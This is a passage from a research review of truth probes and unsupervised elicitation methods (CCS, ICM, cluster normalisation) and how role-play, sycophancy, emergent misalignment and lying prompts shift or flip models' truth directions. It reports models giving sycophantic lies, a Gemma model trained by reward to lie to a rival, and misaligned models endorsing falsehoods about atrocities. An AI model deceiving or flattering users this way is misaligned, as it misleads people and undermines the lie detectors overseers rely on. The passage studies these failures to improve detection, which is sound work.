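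The direction could also flip quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. When the user revealed at the end of the chakra conversation that it had been an evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved partway back. When Gemma generated its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the conversation had much the same effect as the replayed one.

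Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it barely changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect. False content in the prompt is therefore not enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the model has been cast as someone who holds the false view.

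The inversion appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers, so it did not depend on choosing a bad layer. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion version, so larger models may be more prone to it. The opposite-day result also held on Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the questions for the longer conversations too poorly for a useful test.

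Lampinen and colleagues then tried CCS at the middle layer. They trained 100 probes on questions with no preceding conversation and kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions, on which the supervised probe had stayed accurate. On topic questions, they were generally above chance before the conversation and at or below chance afterwards.

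This test comes closest to repeating the 2022 experiment on a recent model, and CCS did not stay accurate. The test was harder, though, because the probes had to work on conversations they were not trained on.

A flipped direction also doesn't show that the truth signal has disappeared. A probe that is reliably wrong still separates right answers from wrong ones, and another direction might classify answers correctly both before and after the conversation. The researchers could have tested this by training a probe with correct labels on topic questions from within the conversations. The consciousness questions have a further problem, because their "factual" answer, that the model has no experiences, is a philosophical judgment. The researchers added the more clear-cut chakra conversation for this reason. They interpret the changes as role-play and caution against reading them as changes in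 what the model believes.

### Role-play that barely moves the probe

The historical role-play experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, which used only supervised probes, seem to suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning a model to play historical figures hardly raised its truth scores for the falsehoods those figures believed. Describing the character in the prompt, or giving the model as many as 32 biographical questions and answers as examples, also had little effect.

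Two deeper kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training starts with a short description of a character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on self-descriptions written in character. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how committed the models were to the falsehoods. They put a false claim in the model's turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Truth scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1.

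| Training | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two cover errors from a character's era, while the score in the last is for false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. The misaligned models' scores for neutral falsehoods barely moved. The first two rows can still be compared with each other, because both methods produce a model that plays the same figures. The method that made the model defend the falsehoods also shifted their truth scores more.

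Even light role-play raised the probe's scores for false claims the character would have endorsed, relative to equally false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 historical characters, with both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. The shift was too small to place the endorsed claims among the true ones.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and their results give this some support. After fine-tuning, falsehoods from the characters' eras scored 0.43 on average. This was only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above the average for ordinary false statements. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but it sounds like science and appears in many old books, so a probe that responds partly to plausibility would score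 it higher than an ordinary falsehood.

The researchers trained a second probe to separate what a character would endorse from what the character would reject. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe isn't just measuring agreement with the character.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the false statements were in the user's turn and the model hadn't written them, so it is unclear whether the model would have made these claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's turn, which answers part of the objection. The researchers still supplied the statements, but Lampinen and colleagues also supplied their test answers, so this can't explain why one direction flipped and the other hardly moved.

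### When the user is wrong

In the experiments so far, the model plays a part because the user has asked it to or because it has been trained to. A model can be sycophantic without being asked or trained to play a part, as long as the user has a mistaken opinion.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods detect this, using Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts within fictional worlds, and moral judgements. Supervised probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

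To collect sycophantic answers, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and mathematics. They then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. An example counted as a sycophantic lie if the model switched from its original choice to the user's. The matching honest example had the same biography and question, but the user favoured the model's original choice. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

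The probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than guessing on these pairs, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But probes trained on sycophantic answers separated the pairs almost perfectly, so the information was available. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of these directions that may not work on another kind.

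Some of the examples may not be lies. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match the user's in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it had been unsure. An unsure model that defers to a professor of physics could have been persuaded, in which case a truth probe should accept the new answer. Ying and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping either only the questions where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5, or only those it had first answered correctly. Both filters gave similar results.

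A second test makes it harder to call the jointly trained direction a truth direction. Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements to make. They labelled the *true* statements as lies, because those went against the user's request. With these labels, a probe that detects literal truth should score near 0, and one that detects whether the model did as asked should score near 1. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither. The joint probe scored well on both this test and the ordinary statements, so it must depend on the context as well as on literal truth.

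The joint direction also seems to contribute little to the model's answers. On the smaller Llama-8B, shifting activations along most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while shifting them along the joint direction slightly reduced it. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting falsehoods without the model relying on it, and such reliance is one of the proposed requirements for a belief.

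Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter base model but 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. Chat training apparently moves a model's representation of sycophantic falsehoods away from its representation of ordinary ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the shift in representation and the increase in sycophancy occur together.

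*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe, to show roughly where in a model the user's opinion starts to determine the answer. The study put a wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions and applied the lens to each layer. Across seven small models, the answers matched the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct and incorrect options were about level in the first ten layers. After that, the correct answer pulled ahead only when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt contained the wrong opinion, the user's answer moved ahead at about layer 19.

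So it isn't quite accurate to say that the model first favors the correct answer and then switches away from it, though the correct answer could still have been present in a form that the logit lens misses. Wang and colleagues also found that "I believe" influenced the models more than "They believe". If this holds for probes too, the third-person Alice experiments may understate how much a user's own opinion would affect a probe.

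Sycophancy itself may not be a single feature. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two cases. In one, the model first corrects a factual error and then gives in when the user pushes back. In the other, it first stays neutral on a matter of opinion and then adopts the user's view. They trained supervised probes to detect giving in, with these AUROC scores:

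| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual cases | Factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual cases | Opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion cases | Opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion cases | Factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of sycophancy look alike in Gemma but quite different in Llama. In both models, a probe trained on a mixture of both did well on each, as joint training did for Ying and colleagues.

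The labels record only whether the model gave in, and matters of opinion have no agreed answer, so these probes do not measure truth. Baez and colleagues also cut each reply down to the part that showed most clearly whether it had done so and read the activations at the end of that part, so the probes may partly recognise the wording of a concession. Still, the difference between the models is a reason not to generalise from one of them, since a sycophancy probe that transfers well in Gemma could miss much of the sycophancy in Llama.

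### Why probes hold in some contexts and flip in others

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains much of this pattern with a small game. The system prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the user, who is either an ally or a rival, asks for its value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a letter from a code that changes every time, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the output.

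On ally prompts, the true value is always the answer the model should give. A supervised probe trained only on these prompts therefore gets the same labels whether the researcher means "true" or "the answer the model should give". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival prompts, the two labels are opposites, so if the probe scores 0.1 as a detector of truth, it scores 0.9 as a detector of the answer the model should give.

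One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival in every test, but the truth was still readable from its final-layer activations. Probes trained on both ally and rival prompts, with the true values as labels, scored an AUROC of 1.000 on rival prompts. Probes trained only on ally prompts averaged 0.006 on the same activations, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model was hiding the truth.

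A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation is a for true texts and -a for false ones, while another is b for texts that give the answer called for and -b for the rest. A difference-in-means probe points from the average false text to the average true one. If the researcher trains it only in honest contexts, where the two features coincide, its weights are proportional to a and b. A true text then gets a score of

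a·a + b·b in an honest context

a·a - b·b in a context that calls for the false answer

| | a | b | True text, honest context | True text, false context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is stronger | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Equally strong | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Answer called for is stronger | 1 | 3 | 10 | -8 |

The first and last probes are indistinguishable in honest contexts, but in a false context one still tracks the truth and the other reverses its answers. Jayabahu produced a real example with Llama-3.1-8B, in which two probes that were both perfectly accurate on ally prompts scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rival prompts.

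This could explain why the choice of layer matters. A network has to represent its upcoming answer more strongly in layers closer to the output, so b should grow relative to a. Consistent with this, Mallen and colleagues' supervised probes transferred better from middle layers than from late ones, and the ally-trained probes in Jayabahu's game flipped in the final layer but were perfect in earlier ones. Middle layers aren't always more reliable, though. Gemma's factuality direction also flipped in the middle of the network, and Sturgeon and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on plain text, carried over to the chat format at layer 56 but not at layers 24 to 30.

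The role of the topic also fits this explanation. After the chakra conversation, Gemma still answered general questions correctly, so the true answer was still the one the conversation called for. The two differed only on the questions where the conversation had changed the model's answers, and those were the questions on which the probe flipped. A story changes what the model has written but doesn't call for false answers afterwards, which may be why it had so little effect.

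Whether the falsehood comes from fine-tuning or prompting doesn't reliably predict whether a truth signal survives. The truth remained readable in fine-tuned quirky models, and also in the models in Jayabahu's game, which were only instructed to lie. Prompting flipped Lampinen and colleagues' probe but barely moved Sturgeon and colleagues' probe. The difference between these two probes more likely comes from their training data. Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on answers in a chat, where a true answer is also what an assistant should say. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on standalone statements, which made it less likely to pick up the assistant's role. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the training data. It also doesn't cover emergent misalignment, which rotated the truth direction far from its original orientation. In that case, the model's representation seems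 to have changed, and not only the probe's reading of it.

Jayabahu's evidence is also limited because the prompt states the value of the flag. The successful probes may therefore be detecting a stored copy of a word in the prompt, which is much easier to preserve than a fact the model has to recall or work out. When the models had to infer the value, none lied reliably enough for a proper test. The probes trained on both kinds of prompt also had about twice as many training examples as those trained on one.

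For a supervised probe, the remedy is to include false contexts in the training data and label them with the truth, as Ying and colleagues did in their joint training and Lampinen and colleagues did in their opposite-day refit. This protects only against the kinds of context included, since the refitted probe flipped again in the chakra conversation. CCS has no equivalent remedy, because its loss can't favour the truth over the answer the context calls for, even when the two differ in the training data. On the quirky models, CCS trained on both Alice's and Bob's questions ended up further from the truth than CCS trained on Alice's alone.

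## Recent stress tests and attempted repairs

Researchers have tried to make unsupervised methods more reliable by removing the rival feature before training, requiring consistency beyond a single contrast pair, and using labels from an easy task to choose between directions.

### Normalising within clusters

If the effect of the final word depends on what Alice said earlier in the prompt, ordinary normalisation removes only part of it, and the rest separates the questions by her opinion. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues group similar questions and normalise each group separately.

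For each contrast pair, they average the activations of the two texts:

m = ½[φ(x+) + φ(x-)]

They cluster these averages without fixing the number of clusters in advance. Within each cluster, they subtract separate "Yes" and "No" averages and rescale. They then train CCS or the PCA baseline as usual.

Clustering the averages is meant to preserve the truth signal by keeping it from affecting the clusters. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so a feature that is 1 for true texts and -1 for false ones averages to 0 for every pair. The effect of the final word is also the same in every average. Alice's opinion is the same in both texts of a pair, so it remains in the average and the questions can be clustered by it.

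Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" text of a pair scores 10 higher than the "negative" text because of the final word. Alice's opinion adds 4 or -4 to this difference, and the review's actual sentiment adds 1 or -1.

| Alice's opinion | Review | Difference | Minus the overall average (10) | Minus the cluster average (14 or 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 15 | 5 | 1 |
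| positive | negative | 13 | 3 | -1 |
| negative | positive | 7 | -3 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 5 | -5 | -1 |

With ordinary normalisation, the sign of the result matches Alice's opinion in every row. With cluster normalisation, it matches the review.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B using two of the 2023 experiments, the one with meaningless added words and the one with Alice's stated opinion. The table shows percent accuracy on the review's sentiment, with the CCS figures averaged over 50 probes.

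| Method | Added words, ordinary | Added words, clustered | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| PCA baseline | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94% with the added words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap between CCS and logistic regression in both experiments. But it hardly helped PCA with Alice's opinion. On this model, most ordinary CCS probes were near chance and only a few matched Alice's opinion, so the gain for CCS can't come mainly from those few. Across six models, the method usually helped, more with the added words than with Alice's opinion. On Phi-2, however, it made the probes worse in the Alice experiment.

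The method can't help when there is no rival feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison of the default, "literal" and "professor" prompts on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements. CCS scored 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the professor prompt, and clustering changed neither figure by more than one percentage point. They conclude that the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself, and say that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character.

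It also depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. It could fail for film reviews. A model that has read an enthusiastic review probably represents the enthusiasm in both texts of the pair, so the enthusiasm remains after the averaging, as Alice's opinion does. If the clusters formed around enthusiasm, every review in a cluster would have the same right answer, and the normalisation would remove the information about that answer along with the effect of the final word.

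A character who is usually right causes a milder version of this problem. If half of all reviews are positive and Alice judges 90% of reviews correctly, then about 90% of the reviews in her "positive" cluster are positive. Subtracting the cluster average then removes most of what the truth contributes, for the same reason that imbalanced answers weaken ordinary CCS. The experiments avoided this by choosing her opinion at random, but a real expert's opinions, or a widespread belief, would usually agree with the truth.

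### An implied opinion that the probes ignored

Laurito and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment with anti-capitalist Alice, whose answers the prompt only implies, but couldn't reproduce the original result on any of three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on companies even with ordinary normalisation, a few were near chance, and none matched Alice's opinion. The PCA baseline was right every time. They think model size is the most likely explanation, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla and may not represent Alice's implied opinion as clearly.

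The models' own answers did follow Alice. On companies, zero-shot accuracy fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. The prompt changed what the models said, but CCS probes trained on that same prompt still found the correct topic. This is much closer than the UnifiedQA result to what the 2022 prefix was supposed to show. A reservation from the original experiment still applies, because the prompt asks what Alice says and a model that names the wrong topic is therefore answering correctly. Even so, the probes tracked the actual topic rather than the answer the prompt called for.

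### Checking a statement against its opposite

Ordinary CCS compares "Yes" and "No" after the same statement. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) also compare the statement with an opposing one. They pair a harmful claim, such as that women are too emotional to lead, with a safe counterpart, then attach "Yes" and "No" to each, giving four texts. They train an ordinary CCS probe on these texts and say they aim to evaluate its consistency, not to improve its accuracy.

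One of their two measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the probabilities for the safe statement (s) and the harmful one (h):

contradiction index = p(s+)·p(h+) + p(s-)·p(h-)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and gives "No" 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 and 0.88, and "No" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77 because the probe accepts both statements. The other measure, polar consistency, checks whether the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. It should be slightly above zero, and a negative value indicates a contradiction.

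Across 16 models, the measures changed little between pairs formed with "not" and pairs that also included reworded opposites. They changed much more when the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", at least on models with two billion or more parameters. This suggests that the probes respond to negation and not just to an extra word. The measures can identify an incoherent probe, but a probe that consistently accepted the harmful statements or tracked what most people think would also score well.

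### Labels that predict one another

Unlike the CCS loss, which both of these methods keep, internal coherence maximisation (ICM) compares the answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Collin Burns, who led the original work on CCS, introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a set of true/false labels that is coherent according to the model, without using the model's activations. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

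The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each question, the model reads all the other questions with their current labels, and the method records the probability that the model then gives to this question's label. The logarithms of these probabilities are added up:

P(D) = Σ log P(label i | question i, all other labelled questions)

If the labels for three questions each get a probability of 0.9, the set scores 3 × ln 0.9, or about -0.32. If two of them get only 0.3 and the third stays at 0.9, the score is about -2.5. By Theorem 1, labels chosen by tossing a coin can reach zero CCS loss, but they would do badly on this score because none of them helps to predict the others.

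Giving every question the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so ICM also subtracts a count of logical inconsistencies, I(D):

U(D) = α·P(D) - I(D)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The rules behind I(D) are simple. For example, two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, and if answer A is better than answer B, then B can't be better than A.

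There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any inconsistencies this creates, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(-Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases over time.

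The last rule lets the search escape from poor early choices. A change that lowers the score by 1 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 1, but only about a one in 22,000 chance when T is 0.1.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models (those without chat training) from the Llama 3 family. On mathematics solutions and TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. They also tested ICM on identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that people find difficult. ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged about 60%.

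They also built a task on which ICM should fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt didn't say so. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing connects the sun with the model's idea of a good poem. So ICM finds a concept the model already associates with the task, which may not be the one the researcher has in mind.

Finally, they trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from ICM's labels. The assistant's average score from a separate reward model used at Anthropic matched that of an assistant trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The original version of the paper used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported a clearer win. In that version, the unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on a public benchmark, compared with 72.2% for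 the human-supervised one, and the resulting assistant won 60% of direct comparisons.

### How much of ICM is needed

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM matter. Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. In another, bootstrapping, the model labels some questions, then uses them as examples in the prompt when labeling other questions, and the process repeats. "Consistent" bootstrapping also enforces the logical rules after each round. None of these methods searches for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may increase predictability indirectly.

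The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between an unassisted model and one given correct labels, as a range across the datasets.

| Method | Labels used as examples in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Consistent bootstrapping | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels carry no information about the answers, so their success must come from showing the model the task and its format. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example performed within a percentage point of correct labels. On the mathematics problems, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while correct ones reached about 68%. Matching correct labels on these datasets is therefore less impressive than it seems.

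Part of the original comparison was also unfair to the unassisted model. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number next. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and the random-label method's accuracy more. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, ten points above the original figure, and about 78% with correct labels. They aren't sure why their results differ. If their numbers are right, the model had little hidden ability left for ICM to bring out.

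They couldn't reproduce ICM either. With the official code and settings confirmed by its authors, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Knowing when to stop at the peak would require correct labels, which ICM's intended users don't have. ICM is also slow because each new label requires the model to reassess all the others. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

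The good results also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, and that labels produced by the same model can't do this.

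They also built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. They think both methods reward directions that separate the examples widely, as the confidence loss does in CCS. This fits the earlier finding that the confidence loss matters more to accuracy than the consistency loss.

### Why coherent labels can share an error

Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary answers, but a widespread false belief isn't arbitrary. Imagine 100 questions on which popular opinion is right 95 times. The true labels and the popular labels differ on only five questions, and both sets can be perfectly consistent. Suppose that, for each of these five, the model gives the popular answer a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4, whatever the labels on the other questions. The popular set then scores higher by 5 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 2. A perfect search would therefore return the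 popular set, or the true set if the probabilities were reversed.

The labels can also reinforce each other. Once the prompt contains a few popular errors, a model that continues text well should be more likely to predict another, much as GPT-J copied false labels from its examples. The logical rules don't prevent this, because someone who believes a myth will normally reject the answers that contradict it.

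*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between copies of a model as ways of maximising coherence. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, which is the set to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available basis for judging coherence because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. But that sample is mostly human writing. If people consistently make the same mistake, the model learns to expect it, and maximising coherence gives no reason to correct it.

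ICM's success on TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to invite common misconceptions, is weaker evidence against this worry than it seems. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset leaks information about the answers. Wen and colleagues describe it as a rule that two different answers can't both be true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, it forces all the answers to a question that have the same correct label to share a predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model confidently labels one of these false, the rule makes it label the others false as well. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also widely recognized as errors, so a model's training data will include many corrections of them, whereas it would include none for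 an error that nobody has noticed.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect methods as simple as theirs to bring out superhuman knowledge, because these methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong. All their results come from datasets with roughly balanced answers and no feature more prominent than the truth.

### Datasets with a more prominent feature

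A group of mostly the same researchers then built datasets without these advantages. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published in February 2026, tests prompting methods and probes on the Llama 3.1 base models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues compared zero-shot prediction, CCS, the PCA baseline and a supervised ceiling with bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. They also included an easy-to-hard probe, a supervised probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

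They read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified mathematics problems. That choice needs labels and, if anything, favours CCS.

Each example in the first dataset gives the model a grade-school mathematics problem with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt asks whether the first solution is more correct than the second. In the modified version, the user adds "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and a number that matches one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the randomly chosen solution instead had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was in a different tense.

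Canavan and colleagues call the first feature sycophancy, but the user only passes on the professor's view. The prompt is therefore more like the Alice experiments than like a prompt from a user who wants to be agreed with. Here, though, a probe can't follow the professor just by detecting a repeated label, because the professor gives a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False". The probe needs activations that reflect which solution has that number and whether the final word favours it.

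A 10-point fall is too small for a probe to have switched entirely to the professor's opinion, which would leave its accuracy at 50%. If a probe that is normally right 80% of the time tracked the professor's opinion instead of the truth on a third of the problems, it would score 70%. Its accuracy could also fall to 70% if it made more errors that were unrelated to anyone's opinion.

The second dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. The third, Civil Comments, contains news-site comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. In both datasets, only the prompt specifies which property to judge.

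All the methods followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and nearly all still did when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead. On Civil Comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as or better than sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The table covers the cases where the prompt asked about the less prominent property, and includes the two remedies described below.

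| Method | LIAR: follows leaning more than truth? | Civil Comments: follows toxicity at least about as much as explicitness? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Yes | No |
| CCS | Yes | Yes |
| PCA baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Yes | Yes |
| CCS loss plus easy labels | Yes | Yes |
| Ensembles of PCA directions | No | Yes |

Surprisingly, the easy-to-hard probe apparently learned a direction that also responds to political leaning, even though its training data consisted of number comparisons and contained nothing about politics. The failures on LIAR may partly reflect missing knowledge, since a model with 8 billion parameters lacks the information to judge many politicians' claims. That would lower agreement with the factual labels, but it wouldn't explain why the verdicts match political leaning instead.

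Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, but it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA, possibly because the professor's agreement with a solution didn't form clear clusters in the averaged activations. The rival feature in Laurito and colleagues' experiments was a single added word or a plainly stated opinion, which should be easier to cluster.

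They also tested two conditions common in real data. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. CCS and PCA, however, performed surprisingly well when trained on mathematics sets that contained only wrong solutions. When they mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics, and bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers as correct.

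### Combining methods

The first remedy adds easy labels to CCS. It trains one probe on a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled task + λ × supervised loss on the easy task

The constant λ sets the weight of the easy task. Canavan and colleagues hoped the CCS loss would find features prominent in the hard task, and that the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth. But the easy labels can only rule out a feature that varies in the easy data. Statements about the sizes of numbers are neither left-wing nor right-wing, so adding a political component to the probe's direction needn't affect its accuracy on them. Adding it may still lower the CCS loss on the political statements. On LIAR and Civil Comments, the combined probe failed in the same way as its two parts.

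The second remedy combines many probes in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 directions, either random or from PCA, and added up their scores in two ways. In the version without labels, each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and -1 otherwise, so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel out. The resulting ensemble represents a consensus, which helps only if the truth is what most of the probes have in common.

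The other version uses the easy labels to weight the directions, which resembles Burns's idea of listing candidate features and then choosing between them. Each direction's weight depends on its AUROC on the easy task:

weight ∝ exp[(AUROC - 0.5)/0.1]

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But if one direction scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.5, the first still gets only 30% of the total weight.

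The PCA ensembles gave the clearest gain on LIAR, where they were the only methods that didn't favour political leaning over truth. This is plausible if the first PCA direction mainly captures politics and truth is in a later one, as Schouten and Bloem found for some of their datasets. The ensembles didn't solve the problem on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried giving every probe in an ensemble the same variance to keep a few large directions from dominating, but this lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor.

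They conclude that both remedies sometimes help but that no technique is reliable across their tests. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, including the full version of ICM, or consistency checks richer than negation, so their results don't rule out a better unsupervised method. Some of the datasets are also artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics.

Even the partial successes are hard to use. Bootstrapping avoided the rival feature on Civil Comments and PCA ensembles avoided it on LIAR, but neither worked on both datasets, and Canavan and colleagues needed the correct labels to find out which had worked. They warn that in a real application, such as looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, an unsupervised method could fail without anyone realising until the consequences were serious.
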